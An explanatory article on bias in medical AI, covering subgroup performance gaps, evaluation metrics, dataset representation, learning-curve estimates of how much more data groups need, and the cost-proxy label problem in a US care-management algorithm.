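# Bias in medical AI: what open data and open science can fix, and the case for local development capacity

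## What bias in medical AI means, and the call for open science

Medical AI is software that learns from the records of past patients to make judgements about new ones, such as whether a chest X-ray shows an enlarged heart or how likely someone is to have diabetes. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 1,247 AI-assisted medical devices by May 2025. Such systems often work less well for some groups of patients than for others. Researchers call this algorithmic bias when the difference is systematic. The groups can differ by race, sex, age or income, but also by things few people would think to check, such as which way the patient faced the X-ray machine.

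One explanation for bias in medical AI is that the badly served groups are missing from the training data, the examples a model learns from. If so, the solution is better data, and open science (sharing data, code and methods for others to reuse) looks like a way to get it. People disagree about how much better data would help, and their disagreement is hard to follow without some idea of how developers build and score a model.

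### How an average can hide a group

The enlarged-heart model that Bissoto and colleagues built is a typical case. They started with 223,228 chest X-rays from CheXpert Plus, each with a label saying whether the heart was enlarged, which the model had to learn to predict. They used four-fifths of the images for training. In training, the model turns an image into a score, and a program compares the score with the label and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly so that the score would have been closer. After many rounds, the model has learned patterns that go with the label, whatever those patterns are. Another tenth of the images were for validation, when developers choose between settings. The last tenth, 22,281 images not used in either earlier stage, were for testing the model.

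A model's test result is usually an average over everyone in the test, so it mostly reflects how the model does on large groups. Suppose 900 of 1,000 test patients belong to one group and 100 to another, and the model is right for 95% of the large group and 55% of the small one. It is then right for 855 plus 55 patients, or 91% overall. A hospital that sees only the 91% cannot tell that the model is wrong for almost half of the small group.

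Accuracy, the share of all results that are right, can mislead even within a single group. *Addressing bias in big data and AI for health care* (Norori, Hu and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example in which 80% of the images are healthy and 20% diseased. A model that labels every image "healthy" is 80% accurate but finds no disease.

Better measures start from four counts. True positives (TP) are sick patients whom the model flags, and false negatives (FN) are sick patients whom it misses. False positives (FP) are healthy patients whom it flags, and true negatives (TN) are healthy patients whom it clears. From these come:

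- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of sick patients whom the model finds.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of healthy patients who get a false alarm.
- F1 = TP / (TP + (FP + FN)/2), a single score that falls with both kinds of error.

AUC, or AUROC, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients, so it needs no threshold (the score above which a patient counts as sick).

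The model that labels everything healthy has a sensitivity of 0 out of 20 and an F1 of 0, which is why Norori and colleagues recommend F1 for imbalanced datasets. That advice now looks outdated. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) found that F1 was the only one of 32 measures to fail both of their requirements: the correct probabilities should get the best expected score, and a measure should either be purely statistical or properly weigh the consequences of errors. F1 ignores true negatives, and it changes when the labels are swapped. If "healthy" is the condition to detect, the same useless model has 80 true positives, 20 false positives and an F1 of 0.89.

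Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting AUC together with calibration (whether the predicted event occurs in 20% of patients given a 20% risk) and a measure of clinical benefit. Their worked example shows why the choice of threshold matters. The model estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and doctors often use a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for each necessary one. At that threshold, among 894 women, the model detected 414 of the 434 malignant tumours (a sensitivity of 95%) and wrongly flagged 164 of the 460 benign ones (a false positive rate of 36%). A higher threshold would reduce the false positives but miss more malignant tumours.

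The enlarged-heart model had an accuracy of 0.87 but a sensitivity of 0.47, so it missed more than half of the enlarged hearts. The published rates imply that about 15% of the test images carried the label, so a model that never detected an enlarged heart would have had an accuracy of about 0.85. Bissoto and colleagues then broke the results down by recorded traits such as race, and by 15 clusters of images that a program had grouped by similarity.

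| Test images | Accuracy | Sensitivity | False positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| White patients | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| Black patients | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.86 |
| Cluster of mainly men with high body mass index | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| Cluster with high model scores | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.67 |

The model misses nine in ten enlarged hearts in the cluster of heavier men, even though its accuracy there is above average. Some of the difference between clusters is an artefact, because the program used the model's own scores to form them, and a cluster of high-scoring images will contain few missed cases. But a check by race or sex alone would not have identified the heavier men as a group.

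The model ranks patients about equally well in the Black and white groups. It finds a larger share of the enlarged hearts among Black patients, but it also gives healthy Black patients nearly twice as many false alarms. Whether it serves Black patients better or worse depends on how much harm a missed case does compared with a false alarm.

This pattern seems to be common in chest X-ray models. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 models in two hospitals that record race. No model showed a statistically significant race difference in AUC in either hospital, though a difference too small to reach significance can still exist. False positive rates did differ. In one hospital, the gap was significant for 107 models, with a median of 12 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. In the other, it was significant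 for 54 models, with a median of 6. Pretraining on race-balanced images did not remove the pattern. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that developers look at the threshold for each group before retraining, but they did not test whether that closes the gap.

In other cases, a model ranks people by risk less accurately in one group than in others. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction*, Pall, Yadav and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a nationally representative US survey and tested it on 1,285,783 people from another. The AUC was 0.717 overall, 0.742 for people under 40 and 0.607 for people aged 60 and over, who have the highest risk of diabetes. The training survey sampled adults of all ages, so a lack of older people in the data is unlikely to explain the gap. Pall and colleagues suspect that older people's multiple illnesses and errors in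 self-reported health play a part.

They could not repeat the analysis by race because 44% of the race and ethnicity entries in the test survey were blank. This obstacle is common. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of FDA-approved devices in which fewer than 4% came with information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% with results by age group. So for most devices on the market, an outsider cannot tell from the published information whether a gap exists.

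### Statistical bias and social bias

The word "bias" refers to several different faults, and much of the disagreement about remedies comes from confusing them. Norori and colleagues distinguish statistical bias, in which a dataset does not match the population it represents, from social bias, which is inequity that can lead to worse outcomes for some groups. A collection of skin images with few dark-skinned patients is an example of the first, and clinicians underestimating women's pain more often than men's is an example of the second. In *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues (2026) instead use "bias" to mean a difference in a model's accuracy or calibration between groups. This is close to what "algorithmic bias" usually means, and either statistical or social bias can cause it.

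A dataset with no statistical bias can still contain social bias. If a health system treats one group late, an accurate record of that system shows late treatment, and a model trained on it learns that late treatment is normal for the group. In *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) also say that even error-free measurement would not keep social inequalities out of datasets. Their recommendations on health data drew on more than 350 contributors from 58 countries.

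Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible model, trained on representative data, will generally perform differently across groups when the groups differ in health. Suppose, for example, that a model sorts people into two classes, with true disease risks of 20% and 60% in both groups, and flags the higher-risk class for doctors to act on. Group A has 80 people in the low-risk class and 20 in the high-risk class, so the model flags 12 of its 28 sick members and 8 of its 72 healthy ones. Group B has 20 people in the low-risk class and 80 in the high-risk class, so the model flags 48 of its 52 sick members and 32 of its 48 healthy ones. Sensitivity is therefore 43% in group A and 92% in group B, while the false positive rate is 11% in group A and 67% in group B.

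Nothing is wrong with the data or the predictions in this example. The groups differ in risk, perhaps because of poverty or poor access to care, and their error rates differ as a result. Several common definitions of fairness therefore conflict. One requires equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates, while another requires equal calibration. Where disease is more common in one group, a model that fits both groups well will meet the calibration test but generally fail the error-rate test. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness. They would keep subgroup tests but interpret them alongside explicit assumptions about why the groups differ. A performance gap alone therefore does not prove that the dataset is at fault, or that a better one would close the gap.

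### The 2021 argument for open science

Norori and colleagues, most of them at the University of Bern, published their article in the journal *Patterns* in October 2021. They support their argument with examples and report no experiment of their own. They start from the premise that many groups have long been absent from biomedical datasets or misrepresented in them, and that a model trained on such data will reproduce the omission at scale. They then trace bias to three sources.

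One source of bias is the data. Most research on people has drawn on participants from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, and AI developers often reuse datasets from that research. Some imbalances cannot be measured afterwards because nobody recorded the relevant characteristics. A skin image gives some indication of skin colour, but a scan does not show a patient's income or sexual orientation.

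Bias from the algorithm here means bias that arises when training favours the most common kind of case, as with the model that labels everything healthy. Developers can shuffle the labels and retrain to see what score chance alone would produce, give rare classes more weight, or cap the error allowed for any protected group. Gadhoumi and colleagues reviewed 35 studies of bias-correction methods, all published by November 2022. Most reported that their method reduced bias, but none had tested it in a real clinical setting, and 29 used data from US sites.

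Human bias enters through the people who choose the problems and build the systems. Developers tend to work on what they consider urgent, which may not be what patients need, and teams with little diversity can build their own assumptions into the design. Norori and colleagues consider human bias one of the hardest kinds to detect.

For open science they rely on a broad definition. Slides that Norori and colleagues prepared for a Bern conference in 2021 take it from a training handbook: research that others can join, with data, notes and methods free to reuse. The article adds that science is not truly open unless it is inclusive by design. On that basis Norori and colleagues propose the following:

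- Share health data under rules that protect privacy, for example through federated learning, which trains one model across several sites while the records stay at each site.
- Adopt common data standards, with patients and communities involved, so that datasets fit together and describe the people in them.
- Generate synthetic data, meaning artificial records or images, for groups with few real examples.
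- Publish the code, so that researchers elsewhere can test a model on their own patients and fine-tune it, that is, train it further on local data.
- Test systems in the field as rigorously as other treatments, and register the study plans in advance.
- Agree on common measures of reliability that include quality of care and patient outcomes.
- Develop explainable models, in which a person can trace the features behind a result.
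- Involve patients in the design, as in OpenAPS, a community project that builds open technology for automatic insulin dosing in type 1 diabetes.

These are proposals, and the article offers little evidence that they reduce bias. For instance, it leaves to future studies the question of whether synthetic data lowers error rates for under-represented groups.

The list also covers more than collecting data. Sharing, standards and synthetic records aim at better datasets, while field tests, explainable models and patient involvement concern how people build and check a system. Norori and colleagues say that a lack of diversity in clinical datasets is "not the only source of bias", so they don't assume that data alone would be enough. Their slides describe open science as "a strong ally" rather than a cure.

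Critics can fairly question the authors' stated focus on data bias and whether their proposals would be enough. Published code helps a hospital only if someone there can run it, test it and act on the result. The computer scientist Nyalleng Moorosi, who wants AI for Africa to be developed in Africa, doubts that better datasets will solve the problem. Settling this disagreement requires asking, for each cause of bias, whether better data would remove it and, if not, what else would be needed.

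## How missing patient groups cause errors, and when more data repairs them

A group with few examples in the training data has little influence on what a model learns. Inflammation, for example, tends to look red on pale skin and purple, brown or grey on dark skin. A model trained almost entirely on images of pale skin can score well by detecting redness, but may miss inflammation in dark-skinned patients.

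Researchers have documented in detail which patients are missing from medical datasets, but they have less often added those patients and measured what changed. Existing experiments suggest that more data can close some performance gaps between groups, while others would remain however many patients developers added.

### Who is in the datasets

Wen, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets*, searched for every open collection of skin images that developers could use to train a skin cancer model. They found 21 collections, with 106,950 images. Only 2,436 of the images came with a skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale of skin colour, which runs from type I (very pale) to type VI (very dark). Ten of those showed type V skin and one showed type VI.

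The other 98% of the images may include more dark-skinned patients, but probably not many. Of the 14 datasets that gave a country of origin, 11 came only from Europe, North America or Oceania, and none came from Africa. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a review of skin AI, notes that lighter-skinned patients see doctors about melanoma more often, so clinics collect more pictures of them. This may partly explain the imbalance.

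*A global review of publicly available datasets for ophthalmological imaging* (Khan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found 94 open datasets of eye images, containing 507,724 images in total. Europe contributed to 34 of the datasets, Asia to 25, North America to 16, North Africa and the Middle East to nine, South America to two and sub-Saharan Africa to one. The country was unknown for 13 datasets. About three-quarters of the datasets gave no information on the patients' age, sex or ethnicity. Some diseases were also poorly covered. Diabetic eye disease appeared in 35 datasets, but cataract, the world's leading cause of blindness, appeared in only four.

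These totals depend heavily on whether one counts patients or images. One eye collection supplied 84,898 images, a sixth of the total, from just 37 people. The sub-Saharan dataset lists 85,550 people from Niger and Ethiopia, about 70% of all the patients that Khan and colleagues could count. But it holds only 1,656 images, so most of those people cannot have a picture in it. Africa is almost absent from the images, even though a count of patients would make it look well represented. The dataset's photographs also show the lining of the eyelid, where doctors look for an infection called trachoma, so they would not help train a model to detect diabetic damage at the back of the eye.

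Skin datasets have the same problem. In the eight datasets that reported how many people took part, 48,419 images came from 5,130 people, an average of more than nine images each. Nine photographs of one patient usually give a model less information about the differences between patients than single photographs of nine patients.

Patients can also be missing because of where they live within a rich country. Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz (2020), in *Geographic Distribution of US Cohorts Used to Train Deep Learning Algorithms*, looked at studies that trained image-reading models on US patients. Of the 56 studies for which they could identify where the patients came from, 40 used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York. Thirty-four states contributed no patients.

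Genome-wide association studies search the whole genome for variants linked to a disease, and researchers use the results to calculate a person's inherited risk. According to Popejoy and Fullerton's *Genomics is failing on diversity* (2016), 81% of participants in these studies were of European ancestry, down from 96% in 2009. Most of the change came from studies of people of Asian ancestry. Norori and colleagues repeat the 81% figure but describe it as a share of studies rather than participants.

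All of these counts are at least five years old, and researchers have since built collections that fill some of the gaps. *PASSION for Dermatology* (Gottfrois and colleagues, 2024) presents nearly 5,000 skin images from about 1,650 patients in sub-Saharan Africa, covering common childhood conditions such as eczema, scabies and fungal infection. *DermAI Clinical Dermatology Acquisition Through Quality Driven Image Collection* (2026) describes how a Brazilian team photographed patients at a university hospital with smartphones and recorded each patient's skin type on a standard form. Wen and colleagues lacked that information for 98% of their images.

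Work on other kinds of images is at an earlier stage. *A Pilot Study Protocol for AI-Assisted Interpretation of Chest X-rays*, from Uganda, describes its planned collection as one of the earliest annotated sets of chest X-rays drawn entirely from a sub-Saharan African population. *Application of AI to Ultrasonographic Images to Aid the Clinical Care* makes a similar claim for ultrasound images of pregnant Ugandan women. Both are plans and report no results.

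A long list of datasets can also overstate what is available. Restrepo, Quion and colleagues (2023), in *A scoping review of the landscape of health-related open datasets*, found 61 datasets covering Latin America. But their list includes Google Maps, Twitter's data service and global COVID-19 dashboards, none of which could train a diagnostic model. One Brazilian government database supplied data for 54 of the 141 articles they reviewed, and researchers created their own dataset for only 23. The clinical datasets included a Brazilian leprosy collection with 1,229 skin images from 222 patients.

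### What the Ugandan skin study measured

An inventory of missing patient groups does not show whether their absence harms anyone. As an example of harm, Norori and colleagues write that networks for classifying skin lesions are often trained on datasets in which an estimated 5% to 10% of patients are Black, and that these networks are about half as accurate as claimed when tested on Black patients. Their source is an early version of a study from Uganda.

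*Using artificial intelligence on dermatology conditions in Uganda* (Kamulegeya, Bwanika and colleagues, 2023) tested a single product, Skin Image Search, an app from the company First Derm. A user uploads photographs of a skin problem, and the app returns the five most likely diagnoses from the 33 it covers. First Derm had trained it on 63,237 smartphone images.

Kamulegeya and colleagues took 173 images that patients had sent to a Ugandan telehealth company between January and March 2018. They excluded 50 for reasons such as blur, bad framing or pen marks, and ran the other 123, all of type VI skin, through the app. Three general practitioners had reviewed each image, and the majority diagnosis counted as correct.

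| Correct diagnosis | Company's own figure | Ugandan images |
|---|---|---|
| Listed first | 31.6% | 8.9% |
| Among the top five | 69.9% | 17% |

On both measures, the app's accuracy was about a quarter of the company's figure, whereas Norori and colleagues report a drop of half. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because the 95% confidence interval for 21 correct answers out of 123 is about 11% to 25%, which is below 35%, half of the company's figure.

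It is much less clear how much of the drop came from skin colour. The study included no light-skinned patients. It compared the app's result on Ugandan images with the result the company had reported, and the Ugandan patients probably differed from the company's usual users in more than skin colour.

One difference was the mix of diseases. Fungal infections made up 33 of the 123 Ugandan images, and the app diagnosed none of them correctly. Kamulegeya and colleagues suggest that the app's training data included too few fungal infections, which are less common in Europe. An app that can identify only 33 diseases will also fail on every other disease, whatever the patient's skin colour.

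The stage of disease may matter too. In Physics World's *AI dermatology tool needs more diverse skin types in its training datasets* (2019), First Derm's founder Alexander Börve, who co-wrote the study, said that African patients often see a doctor later than patients in Europe and the US. An advanced fungal infection can whiten the skin and affect hair growth, and the app mistook such cases for hair loss or psoriasis. Many of the patients were also very young, with a quarter aged four or under, although Physics World described them all as adults.

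Kamulegeya and colleagues' breakdown by disease needs caution because it conflicts with their overall result. They report that the app put the correct diagnosis first for 80% of their 20 dermatitis images, which would be 16 images, but for only 11 images in the whole study. The study also provides no evidence about melanoma, which Norori and colleagues go on to discuss, because its tumour group consisted of scar tissue, cysts and corns.

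The study shows that an app built mainly on patients from the US, the UK and Sweden failed badly on patients in Uganda. Training on images from Uganda would probably help, partly because they would add local diseases and later stages of disease as well as dark skin. Börve estimated that the company needed at least 500 images of each disease on black skin, or 16,500 for 33 diseases. If 5% to 10% of the original training images showed black skin, the set had about 3,200 to 6,300 of them. The study tested a version from April 2018, which First Derm had replaced by June 2019 with one trained on more than 300,000 photographs.

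### Experiments that changed the training data

To find out whether a missing group causes errors, researchers need to change who is in the training data and keep everything else the same. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues did this with men and women in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020). They trained networks on chest X-rays from two large public collections, using five mixes of patients: all men, three-quarters men, half and half, three-quarters women, and all women. They measured the AUC separately for male and female test patients.

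Networks trained only on men did worse on women than networks trained on women did, and vice versa. Even when one sex made up a quarter of the training images, the average AUC for that sex was significantly lower than with an even split. This is much stronger evidence than the Ugandan test, because the experiment varied the composition of the training data.

Balancing the data does not always have this effect. In the chest X-ray models that Lotfinia and colleagues tested, the gap in false alarms remained after race-balanced pretraining, but those models had no clear racial gap in AUC for extra data to close.

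Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, ran the comparison that the Ugandan study lacked. They collected 656 images of biopsy-confirmed cases from Stanford's clinics: 208 showed skin types I and II, 241 showed types III and IV, and 207 showed types V and VI. They matched the darkest-skinned patients to the lightest-skinned ones by diagnosis type, age, sex and photograph date, so that differences in disease or age would not be mistaken for an effect of skin colour.

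Three existing models that judge whether a skin lesion is malignant all did worse on dark skin than on light skin. Researchers then fine-tuned two of the models on some of the new images and tested them on the rest, and the gap closed.

A few hundred well-chosen images were enough to close the gap, which is encouraging for anyone who cannot collect a hundred thousand. But the test images came from the same clinics as the fine-tuning images, so the models may have learned about those clinics' cameras and typical cases as well as about dark skin. The gap might not stay closed in another hospital.

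### Noise, bias and variance

Experiments like these give an answer for one model and one dataset, and developers usually want to know whether more patients would help before they pay to recruit them. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, provide a method for this. They split the error that a model makes on each group into three parts:

- Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the information it has. If two patients have identical records and only one of them dies, no model can predict both outcomes correctly.
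- Bias, in the narrow sense used here, is the error that comes from a type of model that cannot fit the group. A straight line cannot follow a curve, however many points one adds.
- Variance is the error that comes from having trained on one particular sample of patients. A second sample of the same size would give a slightly different model, and the smaller the samples, the more the two models tend to disagree.

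"Model bias" below means this narrow sense, to keep it apart from algorithmic bias. For groups A and B, with N for noise, B for model bias and V for variance, the gap in error is

gap = |(N_A − N_B) + (B_A − B_B) + (V_A − V_B)|

Each part of the error has its own remedy. Data from more patients in the affected group reduces variance. A more flexible model can reduce model bias. Noise falls only with new or better measurements. For example, dense breast tissue can hide a tumour on a mammogram, so results for women with dense breasts are noisier. Collecting more mammograms would not make a hidden tumour visible, but an ultrasound scan might.

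The three differences can also cancel out. Suppose group A has more noise and group B has more variance, but their total errors are equal. Adding patients from group B would then lower B's error and create a gap between the groups. Nobody in group A would be worse off, which is a reason not to judge a change by the gap alone.

Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between two groups, no model can have equal expected error in both unless it is given more information or does worse than the best possible model. Many methods for making models fairer equalise errors in the second way, by adding model bias or variance for one group. In medicine that can mean giving some patients worse predictions than they could have had, so Chen and colleagues argue for examining data collection first.

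#### A worked example

The error of a model usually falls quickly with the first examples and then more slowly. Chen and colleagues describe this learning curve as

error = α × n^(−β) + δ

where n is the number of training examples from the group, α and β set how high the curve starts and how fast it falls, and δ is a floor made of noise and any remaining model bias. More data shrinks the first term but leaves the floor where it is.

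In an invented example, α is 1 and β is ½, so error = floor + 1/√n. Group A has a floor of 0.10 and 10,000 patients, so its error is 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11. Group B has a floor of 0.14 and 400 patients, so its error is 0.14 + 0.05 = 0.19, and the gap between the groups is 0.08.

| Change | Error in A | Error in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.110 | 0.190 | 0.080 |
| Double both groups | 0.107 | 0.175 | 0.068 |
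| Raise B from 400 to 1,600 | 0.110 | 0.165 | 0.055 |
| Raise B from 400 to 10,000 | 0.110 | 0.150 | 0.040 |
| Keep B at 400 and lower its floor to 0.10 | 0.110 | 0.150 | 0.040 |

Including 10,000 patients from each group removes half of the gap. The other half is the difference between the two groups' error floors, and adding more patients of the same kind, with the same measurements, cannot remove it.

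Which patients the developers add matters a great deal. Adding 1,200 patients to group B alone reduces the gap by 0.025, while doubling the whole dataset, which takes 10,400 new patients, reduces it by 0.012. Returns diminish as group B grows, and the next 8,400 patients from that group reduce the gap by only a further 0.015.

As the last row shows, a better measurement that lowered B's floor to 0.10 would help B, with only 400 patients, as much as adding 9,600 patients under the current measurement. If such a measurement exists, it may well be cheaper than adding the patients.

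In practice, a model also uses what it learns from one group to make predictions for others. When Chen and colleagues trained a separate model for each group, errors rose in every group because each model had fewer people to learn from. A model can therefore be more accurate for a small group than you would expect from the group's size, if the disease looks much the same in that group as in others.

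### Estimating how much more data a group needs

A developer can train a model on increasingly large portions of the data and plot each group's error at every step. More patients should help a group whose error is still falling steeply, but probably won't help one whose error has levelled off.

Chen and colleagues first tried this on US census records, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the difference between men's and women's false negative rates fell by 40%. With the full dataset, the model missed 39% of high-earning men and 45% of high-earning women, a gap of 6 percentage points. From the fitted curves, they estimated that unlimited data would reduce the gap to about 4 points.

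The gap in false positive rates, by contrast, was about 0.08 with the full dataset and would still be about 0.08 with unlimited data. A developer who checked only one type of error would not see that more data was helping with missed cases but not with false positives.

To see what else might help, Chen and colleagues looked for groups in which the model's error rates differed most between men and women. Among managers and executives, it missed 41% of the high-earning women but only 16% of the high-earning men. They suggest that "manager" covers too many jobs, and that recording the job in more detail could narrow the gap. In the terms above, this would lower the noise for women.

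Their medical test used the clinical notes of 25,879 adults in intensive care at a Boston hospital. The model predicted from the first 48 hours of notes whether a patient would die in hospital. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up only 3.4% of the data and White patients made up 71%. Black and Hispanic patients had very different error rates even though similar shares of them died (10.9% and 10.3%).

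A small group doesn't always get the worst predictions. More data reduced the error for every ethnic group in this test, but it narrowed only some of the differences between them. Those differences were also much larger for some diseases than for others. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% in one ethnic group to 30% in another. The learning curves could help a hospital with differences like these decide whether to recruit more cancer patients from the groups with high error rates or record more about the patients it already has.

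#### The estimate for women and older patients

Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2024) applied learning curves to diabetes and heart disease in *Disparate Model Performance and Stability in Machine Learning Clinical Support*. They analysed nine sets of data from seven public datasets, drawing two separate samples from each of two large ones. In each set, they compared the youngest 40% of people with the oldest 40%, and women with men where the data recorded sex. Every AUC they report is an average over 66 models.

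Bilionis and colleagues estimate that closing the gaps would take up to 192% more data from older patients and up to 57% more from women. They stress that the groups they compared had equal representation and that the gaps appeared anyway, so the extra data would be a way to compensate for a group that is harder to predict. Both figures have been repeated elsewhere, and Hodder and Bandaru, in *AI Bias*, wrongly present them as the result of older people and women being "significantly underrepresented" in the training data.

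The age results varied widely between datasets:

| Dataset | Older group | AUC, older | AUC, younger | Extra data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, 1988, 768 people | 33–81 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 192%, older |
| Diabetes, 2014, first sample of 4,400 | 75–95 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 112%, older |
| Heart disease, 1989, 920 people | 57–77 | 0.63 | 0.73 | No amount would be enough |
| Heart disease, 2010, 4,240 people | 52–70 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 46%, younger |
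| Heart disease, 2020, 10,000 people | 66–98 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 8%, older |

The 192% comes from a dataset of 768 people, published in 1988, in which the "older" group starts at age 33 and the younger group is aged 21 to 23, so it is weak evidence about elderly patients. The two samples of the 2014 diabetes data, where the older group was at least 75, are more relevant. Their estimates of 112% and 129% give some support to the idea that older people may need about twice as much data. But in other datasets the figure was as low as 5%, and in two of the nine the younger group needed more.

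The 57% figure for women has a different weakness, which is that the model was barely better than chance for both sexes in that dataset, with an AUC of 0.53 for women and 0.56 for men. Adding 57% more women would at best raise the AUC for women to 0.56. The paper's table also gives a higher figure for women, 66%, which the text leaves out. In four of the eight datasets that recorded sex, it was men who needed more data, by 3% to 48%.

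The method also makes the estimates uncertain. Bilionis and colleagues extended the last stretch of each learning curve as a straight line and kept the lowest of three estimates to avoid exaggerating the gap. But learning curves usually flatten, and a straight line doesn't capture that.

With 400 patients in the invented example, group B's error is falling by 0.0000625 for each patient added. A straight line at that slope would bring B level with A after 1,280 more patients. On the true curve, B would never reach A's error of 0.11, because its own error cannot fall below 0.14. Bilionis and colleagues identified one curve that had already flattened, for older patients in the 1989 heart data, but others could flatten later, so their percentages are best read as minimums.

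They also tested how stable the predictions were by training many models on different parts of the same data and measuring how often two of them gave the same person the same answer. This is close to measuring variance directly. Consistency did not differ significantly between men and women, but in four of the nine datasets older people got less consistent answers than younger ones, meaning their predictions depended more on which other people happened to be in the training data.

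Inconsistent predictions suggest that more data could help. The 1988 diabetes data fit this pattern, since predictions for the older group were unstable and the learning curve was still rising. The 1989 heart data also fit. Predictions for older patients were about as consistent as those for younger patients but less accurate, and more data appeared to bring no improvement. The 2014 diabetes samples do not fit, because they showed no difference in consistency but still appeared to need much more data. A stability check therefore gives a useful hint about whether more data would help, but a learning curve is still necessary.

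When more data no longer improves a model's accuracy, it makes sense to look for a measurement that would tell the patients apart. Pall and colleagues' diabetes model, which ranked older people least accurately, may need such a measurement. If older people's reports of their own health contain errors, more survey answers of the same kind would repeat those errors, but a blood test might avoid some of them.

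Learning curves also depend on two assumptions that often fail in medicine. New patients must resemble the existing patients from the same group, which they may not if they come from a different hospital, and the labels must be correct. Chen and colleagues explicitly set aside labels that carry historical bias. If a dataset uses the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed, the learning curve can fall smoothly while the model gets better at predicting cost rather than need.

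## Wrong labels and faulty measurements that more data does not correct

A model can learn the wrong thing even from a dataset that includes every group in the right proportion, because it learns to predict whatever the label records. If the label is the cost of care, a patient who needed treatment but never got it looks the same as one who needed none. Cost is then a proxy label, which stands in for something nobody measured directly.

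### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

Many US health systems give patients with complex needs extra help, such as a dedicated team of nurses and more primary care appointments. This help is expensive, so the systems use algorithms to find candidates for it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this type to about 200 million people in the US each year.

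The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from the past year, including diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs but not race, to predict the total cost of the patient's care the following year. The hospital in the study automatically marked patients for enrolment if their scores were in the top 3%. It referred patients above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who considered whether the programme would help.

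Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, claims and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, all of them insured. They checked whether a score meant the same thing in both groups:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

Here R is the score, and E[Y | R, Black] is the average of an outcome Y among Black patients with that score.

Black and white patients with the same score had roughly equal costs, but Black patients were sicker. At the median score, care in the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, 26% more than the 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

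The reason was that, among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the health system spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues list possible causes, including transport, competing demands from work and childcare, lower trust in doctors and discrimination, but they could not separate their effects with the data they had.

Comparing average spending would not have revealed the problem, because Black patients' care cost 12% more than white patients'. But Black patients also had 58% more chronic conditions. Leaving race out of the inputs did not help either, probably because the previous year's costs and procedures already reflected the lower spending on Black patients relative to how sick they were.

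### Why ten times as many records would not help

Suppose care costs 2,000 a year for each chronic condition in group A and 1,400 in group B, and the model has learned both costs perfectly. A programme admits anyone with a predicted cost of 10,000 or more.

| Chronic conditions | Predicted cost in A | Predicted cost in B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10,000 (admitted) | 7,000 |
| 7 | 14,000 (admitted) | 9,800 |
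| 8 | 16,000 (admitted) | 11,200 (admitted) |

A patient in group A qualifies with five conditions, while a patient in group B needs eight.

Suppose the developers collect ten times as many records from group B. If the model's estimate of B's cost per condition had been 1,400 give or take 100, the new records would narrow it to 1,400 give or take about 30. Patients in group B would still need eight conditions to qualify, because that requirement comes from the 1,400 figure itself, not from the uncertainty around it.

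If the model's label were the number of conditions, it would treat the two groups alike. With the same number of places in the programme, the cutoff for both groups would fall between five and eight conditions, and some patients in A would lose their places to sicker patients in B.

### What happened when researchers changed the label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two-thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the rest. The models used the same kind of inputs and differed only in whether they predicted total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) or the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

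| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the high-risk group. The illness model identified fewer of the most expensive patients, which matters to an insurer that wants to save money. But these programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, and the illness model was almost as good as the total cost model at identifying patients with high avoidable costs.

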